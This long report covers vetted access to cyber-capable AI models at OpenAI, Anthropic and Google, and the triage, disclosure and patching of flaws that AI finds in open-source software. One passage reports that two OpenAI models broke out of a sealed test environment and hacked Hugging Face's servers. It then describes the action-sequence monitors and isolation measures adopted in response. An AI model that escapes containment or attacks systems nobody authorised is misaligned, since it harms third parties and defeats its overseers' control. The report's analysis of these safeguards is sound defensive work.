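Some businesses want zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. But without records, OpenAI would struggle to notice an attacker who splits an attack into many harmless-looking requests. Daybreak approval therefore doesn't include zero data retention, and a project with zero data retention must generally use a system called Private Safety Processing to access GPT-6 Cyber. According to CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, OpenAI wants that system to reveal dangerous patterns while limiting access to the customer's sensitive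 information.

### A hospital and a testing firm apply

Blue would suit a hospital whose six-person security team investigates alerts, takes apart malware from staff laptops and checks that patches have worked. The hospital's administrator would apply, complete the business check and turn Blue on for those six people, while the doctors who draft letters in ChatGPT would keep the standard safeguards. The security team should then be able to ask GPT-6 Sol for a demonstration of a known attack and run it on an isolated server before and after installing the patch.

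Under Blue, the team can't use any of the specialised cyber models. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably refuse to attack the hospital's live patient-record system, since OpenAI says the model still declines penetration tests of live systems under Blue. The team can't share its access with an outside contractor or test the record supplier's servers without the supplier's permission. If the team finds a flaw in an infusion pump's software, OpenAI's guides to Daybreak don't specify whether it must inform the manufacturer.

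The hospital could hire a penetration-testing firm to attack the live system with its permission. Red fits the firm's work, and OpenAI's rules allow users to test systems they don't own if the owner has explicitly authorised it. But OpenAI restricts ordinary Daybreak access to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which is what the firm sells. On the plainest reading, the firm could use Red for its own research and its own network, but would need a separate arrangement to use it for paying clients.

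Under OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, a security company can build approved abilities into a product, or run a managed service in which its trained staff operate the model and customers receive only the results. If OpenAI accepts the firm, its testers could use the model on the hospital's systems, within the limits the hospital had authorised. They would need separate approval from OpenAI to use GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals, including self-employed testers, can apply only for Blue.

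### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would also place the same two applicants in different tiers. The hospital would probably get Defense Access, which covers incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected flaws. Anthropic recommends this tier for most operators of critical infrastructure and aims to decide on applications within two days. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users for this tier.

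The testing firm would apply for Red Team Access, which covers penetration tests and exploit development for up to 75 people. It could qualify with one of several credentials in its own name, such as accreditation from the testing body CREST or a recent CVE that credits the firm. A smaller firm without such a credential needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of a recent job. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, but applicants can see what to prepare much more clearly than they can from OpenAI's broad factors.

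Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though by early December high demand was slowing reviews. The firm could use Defense Access while it waited. It would need further approval for client work, much as it would at OpenAI, and would have to apply separately for each service. The firm's staff would have to review everything before the client received it, and the client could never prompt the model or see its raw answers.

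Independent bug bounty researchers don't need this approval, provided the work isn't for a client. Anthropic counts independent research and coordinated disclosure as internal use, even when the flaw is in someone else's software.

Anthropic works with the US government to review every new application for Specialized Access, the highest tier. In October, the two were also working to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad. A European grid operator might therefore need to satisfy American officials as well as Anthropic.

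Every tier prohibits some uses, including mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage. Anthropic drew a similar line before it introduced the tiers. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separated work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from risky work that defenders also do, and vetting could unlock only the latter.

### One model under two names

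Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with two levels of safeguards. In August, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a first step towards wider access. By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber separately from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two models differ in skill as well as in what they refuse.

Anthropic's method lets the public use a very capable model for everything except security work. But the model behind Fable's blocks has the skills of Mythos, so anyone who got around the blocks could use those skills. At OpenAI, an unvetted user who got past the filter on GPT-5.6 Sol would still face the refusals OpenAI trained into the model. On the August test of advanced requests, those refusals alone stopped about 98% of them. But OpenAI did not design that test to measure how well the model resists someone trying to trick it, so a determined attacker might succeed much more often.

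Governments can also interrupt access, whatever the developer decides. In June, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the Arab News article *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. A hospital that had built its defences around one of those models would have needed a substitute.

### Google's restricted models

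In July, Google initially offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners only through its patching tool, CodeMender, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (2026). Because the model ran nowhere else, Google could allow CodeMender's defensive functions and block other cyber activity, so it had less need to guess the purpose of each request.

The model was still useful in that form. In Google's tests on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it found 55 confirmed problems, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. Google did not report a comparison with the much stronger Mythos Preview. The weakness of this approach is that security teams often need to ask questions that no patching tool is designed to handle, especially during a break-in.

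Google moved closer to the other two companies' approach with the Fairwind Program, which admits selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The programme's first model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, has looser safeguards on security work than the public version, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*.

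Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* allows malware analysis, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) and authorised attack simulations. A member may give access only to its internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams. It must require phishing-resistant logins and track how its employees use the model. Google therefore has to trust the member to do some of the monitoring.

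Google has since released general-purpose models to vetted groups first, too. At the end of September, it released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, planning to collect their feedback before a wider release. A month later, it also gave defenders in Fairwind first access to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026).

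### Identity, permission and intent

A passport can establish who an applicant is, but not what they plan to do or whether the owner of a system has agreed to a test. OpenAI's policy forbids dual-use work with malicious intent or without authorisation, but when it approves an applicant, OpenAI has little more to go on than the applicant's description of their plans.

To address permission, Anthropic requires an in-house or government red team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also requires background checks on users of its two higher tiers. Both measures depend on the applicant's honesty, and a dishonest employee with a clean record would pass.

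This is why the companies keep monitoring users after approving them. Anthropic requires nearly everyone in its programme to let it retain data, with exemptions for some organisations. By default, it also requires human review of requests that its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support that review, so Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who are exempt from data retention. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it treats offering clients a service without its approval as grounds for removal.

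Withdrawing access doesn't remove an exploit the user already has. Monitoring is more useful against someone who needs many sessions to complete an attack or who fears being identified. The identity check also gives the developer a name to pass to the police.

### Stolen access

An attacker who can't pass the vetting may try to use the account of someone who has passed. Hardware keys make this harder, but they protect only the sign-in. Afterwards, the service gives the user's browser or program a temporary credential, and a thief who copies that credential may not need the key.

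Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* describes the resulting trade-off for automated work. If a program's connection depends on a hardware key, a person has to be present to use the key at least once, which could cause outages. If later requests don't need the key, someone could steal the session. A security team that scans code all night can't have an employee touch a key for every request, so some risk of session theft is hard to avoid.

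Anthropic limits how long stolen credentials can be used. Defense Access users must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December Anthropic will no longer accept static or long-lived keys in that tier. It recommends a system in which programs prove their identity and receive short-lived credentials instead. OpenAI's allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber restricts where a key works. Neither measure would stop an attacker who had taken control of an approved employee's computer, because the requests would come from the right machine with valid credentials.

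### Honest users who get refused

Advanced models were refusing a high share of many defenders' requests in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI had heard the same complaint from researchers who used GPT-5.5-Cyber, and it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly in response. The security company SpecterOps said that in under a day the new model finished work that earlier models hadn't managed in weeks of occasional attempts. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, which doesn't separate the effect of fewer refusals from that of greater skill.

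OpenAI's completion rates are the closest thing to a measure of wrongful refusals, but they only show how often a model carried out an advanced request. To count wrongful refusals, OpenAI would need to know which requests came from people with permission, since a model may be right to refuse a stranger the same help it should give a testing firm. Anthropic warns approved users that it may still block permitted work, but doesn't estimate how often.

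In August, OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Blue after correcting a technical error in its verification process, and apologised for the disruption. It didn't disclose how many accounts it had removed or whether the error had let in people who should have failed. It invited users who had received an email about the error to reapply, but at that time it allowed no retries or appeals for others who failed verification.

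In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user wrote that Blue had worked until 18 August and stopped the next day. The site then displayed a message that either it couldn't verify the user's identity or the account was ineligible. A few forum posts can't show how common this was, but they do show how it affects someone who loses a tool in the middle of a job. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

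OpenAI's August announcement and Anthropic's December guide give no figures for applicants approved or rejected, legitimate requests refused, or users caught misusing a model. Google's count of more than 650 Fairwind partners doesn't show how many organisations it turned away. Outsiders therefore can't judge how many attackers or defenders the vetting stops.

### When an authorised test leaves its scope

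Vetting addresses the risk that a person will misuse a model. It does not address the risk that a model will attack systems nobody asked it to attack, as happened during some authorised tests in 2026. According to Arab News, OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a sealed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An identity check would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the test itself.

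OpenAI now monitors its models by examining sequences of actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to get around safeguards, according to CX Today. A filter that checks actions one at a time might allow every step of an attack, because each step can look like ordinary work. Legitimate testers also list files, read settings files and open connections. Google also monitors Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning to keep it within what users intended.

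OpenAI recommended that Daybreak customers run security work in isolated environments, away from the open internet and sensitive live systems. It also told them to specify which systems and actions they had authorised, and to test the boundaries regularly. A hospital, for example, would give the model a copy of a server to examine and block its connection to the ward computers, rather than just telling the model to stay away from them.

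OpenAI also strongly encouraged customers to use an automatic review mode in Codex. A separate check reviews any action that needs extra permissions before the model can carry it out, and can block actions that risk serious damage. The announcement did not make the mode compulsory, so customers could still give the model full access to the machine.

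## Checking findings before they are reported

A model that searches software for flaws produces a list of suspected ones. Some entries are mistakes, some are duplicates, and some are real but harmless. If nobody sorts the list before reporting it, the maintainer has to. Mozilla, in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), pointed out that asking a model to find a "problem" in code is cheap and easy, while responding to the resulting report is slow and expensive.

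### From a suspicion to a report

The checker starts triage by trying to reproduce the flaw, feeding the model's suggested input to a clean copy of the latest version of the software. For memory errors, the checker often uses a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. Logic bugs are harder to confirm because nothing crashes. The checker has to show, for example, that an account without permission could read a private file.

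The checker then looks for duplicates. One missing check may let two inputs crash a program in different places, and a single fix would cure both. Crashes in the same place may also have different causes. Anthropic (2026) publicly lists flaws whose details it has released, and one entry for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP gives the crash location as a line in the memory-checking tool's own code. Many unrelated flaws could stop a program on that line, so the checker has to work out what caused each crash.

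A flaw may be real but out of an attacker's reach. Anthropic's list gives a high rating to a memory overflow in FreeRDP's server that someone can trigger before logging in. It gives a low rating to an overflow in the smart card software OpenSC that occurs when the program reads a profile (a kind of settings file), presumably because a stranger can seldom supply that file.

Whether an attacker can reach a flaw also depends on what the attacker already controls. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to break out of it. When a model looks for ways out, Mozilla lets it alter Firefox's own code, provided the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. This is fair because an attacker who had taken over the process could do the same. If the model altered the privileged part of the browser, it might find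 only a flaw that its own changes had introduced.

Next, the checker rates the flaw's severity and looks for an existing fix. A model that scans last month's release may find a flaw the developers have already fixed, and reporting it would waste their time.

The last step is writing the report. The Firefox team told Anthropic's researchers that a minimal test case, a detailed proof of concept and a candidate patch had made their reports trustworthy (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). A minimal test case is the smallest input that still triggers the flaw, perhaps ten lines of a web page instead of a thousand, so an engineer can see which lines matter.

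The checker has to test the patch too. Ben Asher and colleagues built tools that reran the original input to confirm that it no longer triggered the flaw, then ran the software's existing tests to see whether the patch had broken anything else. They could not guarantee that a patch which passed both was ready to use, because it might block the one input in the report without adding the check that the code lacked. In its disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to label reports that began with an AI model, to state where each patch came from, and to help the maintainer turn it into a production-quality fix.

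### From 37,966 candidates to 5,087 reports

Anthropic publishes counts for each stage of its open-source scanning. On 2 November 2026 they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers through the firms' review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly to maintainers | 3,225 |
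| Total reported | 5,087 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any triage. Anthropic has engaged six outside firms to reproduce candidates, judge whether they are real, rate them and write the reports. The firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates. They rejected 367 and judged the other 6,009 to be real, a true positive rate of 94.2%.

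The 94.2% rate may not hold for all 37,966 of Claude's findings, because the firms did not review a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity, and nobody has shown that the other 31,590 are as likely to be real. If only half of those were real, the total would be about 21,800 rather than nearly 36,000, and the overall rate would be 57%. VulnCheck similarly thought that many of the 23,019 candidates Anthropic had in May might not survive triage.

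The bias could run in either direction. In May, the rate for findings the model itself had rated high or critical was 90.6%, slightly below November's rate for findings of every severity, so putting serious findings first may not have inflated the result. Selecting findings with a clean, repeatable crash might have, because they are easier to review than vague suspicions and also more likely to be real. Anthropic could settle much of this by asking the firms to check a random sample of a few hundred remaining candidates.

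"Valid" also includes real flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker could not normally reach the code. Anthropic counts these because the firms give their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report. The firms can also make mistakes. Anthropic therefore describes the number of true positives as only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take longer to appear. It knew of 629 patches by then.

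This partly explains why the firms judged 6,009 findings valid but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,147 may have been duplicates or not worth fixing. Anthropic also says many confirmed flaws are still unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. The headline figures don't show how many of the 4,147 fall into each group.

Most reports (3,225, or 63% of the total) bypassed the firms, and Anthropic warns that these direct reports may contain false positives. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 findings this way and said it sometimes did so at a maintainer's request. By November, it listed such requests as an additional reason for direct reporting, which implies that it also sent some reports without being asked. Its disclosure policy says that a report "generally" reflects a finding confirmed by a human researcher. That is hard to reconcile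 with the November figures, unless Anthropic's own staff checked most of the direct reports before sending them.

Anthropic also discovered that many findings it had sent to maintainers were duplicates of its own earlier findings. It stopped counting these, along with some findings it had withdrawn, so three of its totals were lower in November than in October, including the total reported and the number reported directly. The count of reports that came through the firms did not fall. This suggests that the firms caught more of the duplicates, although new reports could have offset any that were removed from their count.

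### Severity is harder to judge

A model can find a real flaw but misjudge its severity. By 22 May, the outside firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The model had therefore overrated the severity of 493, or almost a third, of the real flaws.

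A maintainer who trusted these ratings would often have dropped other work for a flaw that could wait. An inflated rating may do more harm than a false report, because a false report fails as soon as someone tries to reproduce it, whereas showing that a real flaw is less serious than claimed requires working out what an attacker could do with it.

Anthropic used the same results to estimate that it would end up with nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, which is 62.4% of the 6,202 findings that the model had given those ratings. This is safer than applying the November rate to every candidate, because it applies the rate only to findings that the model rated similarly. But it still assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings resembled the ones that reviewers picked first.

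The May figures don't measure how often Mythos Preview rated a flaw too low. It had rated another 16,817 findings medium or low, and if some of them deserved a higher rating, they would be waiting behind less serious flaws. Anthropic now records up to three ratings for each finding, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer, so it could eventually measure how often findings are rated too high or too low. When Anthropic disagrees with a maintainer about severity, it generally accepts the maintainer's view, with exceptions such as when it has credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

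Mozilla rates severity more simply. It rates a flaw high if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it, and moderate if the victim would also have to take unusual and complex steps. It keeps the critical rating for flaws that are already public or under attack. To decide whether a memory error is high, Mozilla looks at the type of crash and generally doesn't try to build an exploit. Its engineers assume that any such error might be exploitable with enough effort. They will sometimes overrate a flaw as a result, but they are less likely to dismiss a dangerous one and have more time to find and fix others.

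### How Mozilla came to ask for unchecked findings

Anthropic turned to Firefox because it needed a harder test for its models. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve nearly every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Ben Asher and colleagues collected past Firefox flaws and asked the next model, Opus 4.6, to find them in old versions of the browser. Opus 4.6 found a high percentage, but some of them might have been in its training data, so the team had it search the current version for unreported flaws.

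After twenty minutes, Claude reported a flaw in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. It was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. One researcher reproduced the flaw in a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, and two colleagues then confirmed it. The team filed a report in Mozilla's bug tracker only after these checks, and included a description and a patch that Claude had written and the team had tested. In the meantime, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

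While the team was working through these crashes, a Mozilla researcher contacted them. They compared methods, and Anthropic shared a few more flaws it had checked by hand. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each finding, even if it wasn't sure a crash was related to security.

Mozilla had good reasons to prefer this. According to its *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, each report came with a small test case that let its security team reproduce the problem quickly, and its engineers began landing fixes within hours. Mozilla's staff were also better placed to judge which crashes mattered. Ben Asher and colleagues admitted that when they hunt for bugs in other people's software, there is always a chance they have missed something critical about the code. Mozilla explained its triage process and Anthropic adjusted what it sent to match,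 so some filtering remained after the three-person check ended.

Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs, 14 of them for high-severity flaws, and shipped most of the fixes in Firefox 148 on 24 February. The other 90 or so reports described crashes and logic errors that were not security problems, and Mozilla fixed most of those too. By a strict standard, only about a fifth of the reports described a vulnerability. But holding back the rest would have saved Mozilla little work, because it wanted to fix ordinary bugs too.

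The reports still created a lot of work for Mozilla. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) that the company brought in several engineering teams and mobilised much as it would for a security incident.

### What Mozilla fixed with each model

After fixing the first batch, Mozilla built its own system on top of its existing setup for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash. Mozilla used the system to give a model one file, tell it that the file contained a bug, and ask it to find the bug and build a test case. It ran many of these searches in parallel and fed the results into its normal process for removing duplicates, triaging bugs and shipping fixes.

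Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on high-risk code, but they only read the code and raised too many false alarms. A model that could run test cases was able to discard suspected flaws it could not reproduce. With Opus 4.6 and this kind of search, Mozilla found dozens of vulnerabilities beyond Anthropic's original batch, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026).

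Mozilla then put Mythos Preview into the same system. The model found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The Firefox team fixed 423 security bugs during April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and another 111 came from Mozilla's internal work. Roughly a third of those 111 were flaws that Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, a third came from other models, and a third came from older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounted for a little over 300 of the 423 fixes.

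Mozilla credited both better models and better techniques for the rise from 22 flaws found with Opus 4.6 to 271 with Mythos Preview. The 22 came from a two-week search by Anthropic, while the 271 came from a system that Mozilla's engineers had spent weeks tuning to Firefox, so the increase does not measure the models alone. A fair test would run both models through the finished system on the same code for the same cost, and Mozilla has not published one.

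Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) reported in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla was still using leading models to find and fix flaws in the autumn, but they gave no totals for each model, which makes these later results harder to break down. They also cautioned against judging security by CVE counts. In Firefox 150, three CVEs covered 316 internally discovered bugs. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw it finds, so its count could rise sharply even if the number of flaws stayed the same.

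### When unchecked findings are better

Mozilla could use unchecked findings because it could reject bad ones quickly. Suppose a developer sends 100 findings and half are wrong. A team that runs the test cases automatically might discard the 50 bad ones in minutes. A volunteer who needs an hour to check each finding would lose more than a working week to the bad ones.

Fixing flaws also takes people: more than 100 contributed code to Mozilla's effort this spring, and few open-source projects have nearly that many. If a project has two maintainers who are already behind, an unchecked list of findings mostly lengthens their queue, even if every entry is correct. The developer would do better to send them a few checked reports, starting with the most serious.

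The strongest argument for sending findings unchecked is that checking delays them. Anthropic has about five unreviewed candidates for every one that the firms have reviewed, and an attacker may find some of the same flaws before the review is done. A maintainer who can do the checking is better off learning of a suspected flaw now than receiving a polished report months later.

Maintainers know better than the developer how much of this work their project can take on, so they should decide whether to receive unchecked findings, as they did with Firefox. A developer that sends unchecked findings without being asked makes that decision for them. It should at least label the findings as unchecked and attach a test case to each.

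### OpenAI's rules and results

OpenAI's written policy calls for more consistent checks than Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), staff validate each finding for its effect on security, and a security engineer reviews every report that began with an automated system. When an engineer finds the flaw, a second engineer reviews the report. Reports typically give the impact, the affected versions and, where possible, the steps to reproduce the flaw. The policy has no exception for maintainers who would prefer raw findings, though OpenAI reserves the right to depart from it.

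Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for scanning a customer's code, tests likely flaws in an isolated environment before showing them to the user. During a 30-day trial, the tool scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security*.

OpenAI said that false positives fell by more than 50% during the trial, and findings with inflated severity by more than 90%. These are relative figures. A drop in false positives from 60% to 30% and a drop from 10% to 5% are both 50% reductions, but a tool with a 30% rate would still waste much of a maintainer's time. Without the starting rates, nobody can compare Codex Security with Anthropic's 94.2%. The fall in inflated severity is still encouraging, because Mythos Preview did worst on severity.

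In June, OpenAI started a programme for open-source projects with the security company Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review the findings first to reduce the burden on maintainers. SecurityWeek reported that the engineers also remove duplicates and develop patches before anything reaches a project, and that more than 30 projects had signed up, including cURL, Go and Python.

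Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists the first results as 64 proposed code changes and 51 reported issues, 19 of which the projects had already closed with a fix. The public count doesn't show how many flaws the engineers confirmed, because it leaves out most reports sent through private channels and includes general improvements, such as an automatic security check that Trail of Bits added to python.org's build process.

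OpenAI's own automated system validated the 948 flaws from its November run over the Linux kernel, whereas outside firms judged Anthropic's 6,009 findings. Neither total measures how many flaws maintainers accept.

### Google's rules and results

Google has people check findings at different points in its several bug-finding projects. A Google spokesperson quoted by Dataconomy (2025) said that the company's agent Big Sleep finds and reproduces each flaw without help, and that a human expert reviews the report before it goes out. The agent's first published batch, in the summer of 2025, contained twenty flaws in open-source software such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick, according to Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*.

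Since July 2026, Google has also combined fuzzing, an older, non-AI method of finding flaws, with AI-written repairs. Its free OSS-Fuzz service uses fuzzing to find memory errors in open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts the service's false positive rate near zero, since each finding comes with a crash. CodeMender, Google's patching agent, then works out the cause and writes a fix. Google tests that the fix compiles, stops the crash and breaks nothing else, and its engineers review each patch during the trial period. Google does not send AI-written patches to projects that restrict them. Kilian and Ingram did not report how many patches maintainers had accepted.

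This method avoids many false reports but limits what Google can find. Fuzzing mainly exposes errors that make a program crash, and years of fuzzing had missed some of the flaws that models found in Firefox.

Google Cloud says that, for its customers, CodeMender can go further by building a working exploit and running it in an isolated environment to prove that a flaw is dangerous before fixing it. Mozilla takes the opposite approach to memory errors. A successful exploit is stronger proof than a crash, but a failed attempt may only mean that the model wasn't skilled enough. A team that ignored every flaw without an exploit would therefore leave some dangerous ones unfixed.

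Google's threat researchers use another system, AVDH, which passes code through a series of specialised agents. The first agent identifies the type of software and decides which parts to skip, and a person reviews that plan before the search begins. A mistake at this stage could misdirect every later agent.

AVDH has produced tens of thousands of findings, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. The researchers reported dozens of flaws that qualified for a CVE from its work on widely used web extensions and open-source projects. Twelve had received one, and another dozen were going through disclosure. These counts don't give an error rate, because a finding can be real without qualifying for a CVE, and many may not have been checked yet.

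## Reporting to maintainers and getting fixes made

Once a finding has passed its checks, the finder has to report it to the people who can change the code. A large software company usually has a security team with a published contact address, but an open-source project may have a single volunteer maintainer. The finder then has to work out who that is, how to reach them privately and how many reports they can handle.

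### The steps from report to fix

Even a small repair can involve many people. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported a flaw in how the Linux kernel accepts network connections. If a connection arrived with certain rarely used options, the kernel could free the memory holding them while another processor core was still reading it. The four-line repair makes the kernel wait until every reader has finished. Kernel developers fixed the stable versions of Linux in mid-October. But most servers run a distribution, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, whose makers package the kernel and issue their own updates. Ubuntu and Red Hat were still working on theirs on 31 October.

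The finder starts by looking for a private contact, because a post on a public bug tracker would also reveal the flaw to attackers. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* directs finders to the project's security policy, where maintainers explain how they handle vulnerabilities.

A vulnerability report should say that an AI model found the flaw, so the maintainer knows which mistakes to look for, such as an inflated severity rating. It should also include a candidate patch if the finder has one. The developer Lucas Holt asked people who publish flaws to have their AI write a possible fix too, rather than "just drop work on a random person".

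A finder with forty flaws in one project should ask the maintainer how many to send at a time, because the maintainer could overlook the most serious one if all forty arrive at once. If nobody answers, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help.

But a coordinator can't always get a flaw fixed. In July, *Policy Pulse* described seven flaws that the security company runZero had disclosed in FatFs, a library for handling files on storage devices. Manufacturers build FatFs into security cameras, drones and industrial controllers. The library's maintainer did not respond, so each manufacturer had to patch its own copy.

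When a fix appears, the finder should rerun the original attack against it and try some variations. The project may give distributions early, private access to the fix so they can prepare their own updates.

Anthropic and OpenAI make different written promises about these steps:

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Private contact | Notifies maintainers privately | Generally follows the maintainer's own procedure; prefers security email or private GitHub reports |
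| AI label | Labels reports that began with AI | Credits findings to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark" and may name the system involved |
| Candidate patch | Includes one where it has the source code and its tools produce one; offers to help finish it | No promise, but usually gives steps to reproduce the flaw where possible |
| Pace | Tries to agree a pace before sending a project large volumes | No promise |
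| No answer | Aims to go to an outside coordinator after 15 days | May tell coordinators, government agencies or the public, with no set date |
| Testing the released fix | No promise | No promise |

Anthropic is more specific about pace and escalation, which matter most to an overloaded project. Its new timelines apply only to flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027, and it makes an exception to pacing for flaws that attackers are already using.

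OpenAI's policy dates from September 2025, before its models were finding hundreds of flaws, and OpenAI expected to change it substantially. The company already does more than the policy requires. Engineers in its Patch the Planet programme develop patches before contacting a project, and OpenAI said it was reporting the most critical of its Linux kernel flaws first. But only Anthropic has made a written commitment that a maintainer who wants fewer reports can cite.

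Neither company promises to test the fix that the maintainer releases. This is a gap even when the finder has tested its own candidate patch, because the maintainer may rewrite that patch to suit the rest of the code.

### 629 patches for 5,087 reports

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. Maintainers released 532 patches in those 164 days, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate, they would need about 3.8 years to fix the 4,458 flaws still open.

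That calculation assumes that Anthropic sends no more reports. Its total rose by 3,491 over the same 164 days, or about 21 a day, which is more than six reports for every patch. The number of open flaws roughly tripled. In the middle of the year, VulnCheck estimated that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear, so the outlook seems to have worsened, although VulnCheck may have calculated its figure differently.

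The estimate of 3.8 years depends on how many fixes Anthropic detects. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the fix by scanning the code with Claude. If it had missed 300 such fixes since May, the real rate would be about 5.1 fixes a day, and fixing the remaining flaws would take 2.2 years.

Some open reports will also never need a patch, because they are mistaken or describe flaws that a maintainer has good reason not to fix. If a quarter of the open reports fell into these groups, patching the rest would take 2.8 years at the measured rate.

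The rate of fixes could rise as maintainers adopt better tools, or fall as they reach the harder repairs. Patches also lag behind reports, so it is too early to expect many fixes for the flaws Anthropic reported in October.

Looking only at the older reports avoids that last problem. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws, or about 61%, would still have had no known patch more than five months later. In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because it was still early in the usual 90-day period, but by November that period had passed for these reports. Some of the 967 may be duplicates or may have been fixed silently, but there would have to be many such cases for the delay to look small.

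Maintainers appear to fix the most severe flaws first, which makes the backlog less alarming. A project that leaves a minor flaw open for years may be using its time well. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported (14%), and 22 of the other 1,066 (2%).

By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, and Anthropic knew of no response to the other 1,452. Some of those were probably recent, but if Anthropic had passed them all to a coordinator, the coordinator would have had a serious backlog too.

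### Companies that repair their own code

Businesses using Claude Security patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the open-source rate. Microsoft's monthly release fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in September, about ten times the normal number, and more than 1,400 in October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*. Microsoft credited AI bug hunting for the volume.

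These numbers don't measure how efficiently each group works. Anthropic didn't say how many businesses contributed to the 2,100 or how serious the flaws were, and a hundred companies with paid programmers should fix more than a few volunteers can. But the gap is too large to be explained by differences in counting alone.

A company that scans its own code can assign each flaw to the programmer who wrote the faulty line. That programmer knows what the code is for and can test the repair on the company's own systems. An open-source maintainer often writes the repair after a day job, and it has to work for thousands of users whose systems the maintainer has never seen. The maintainer usually can't ask the wider community for help until the repair is ready, because the flaw is still secret.

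Microsoft's customers still have to test and install those 1,400 fixes, though according to an analysis by the security company Fortra, only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities had appeared this year in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

### What maintainers say

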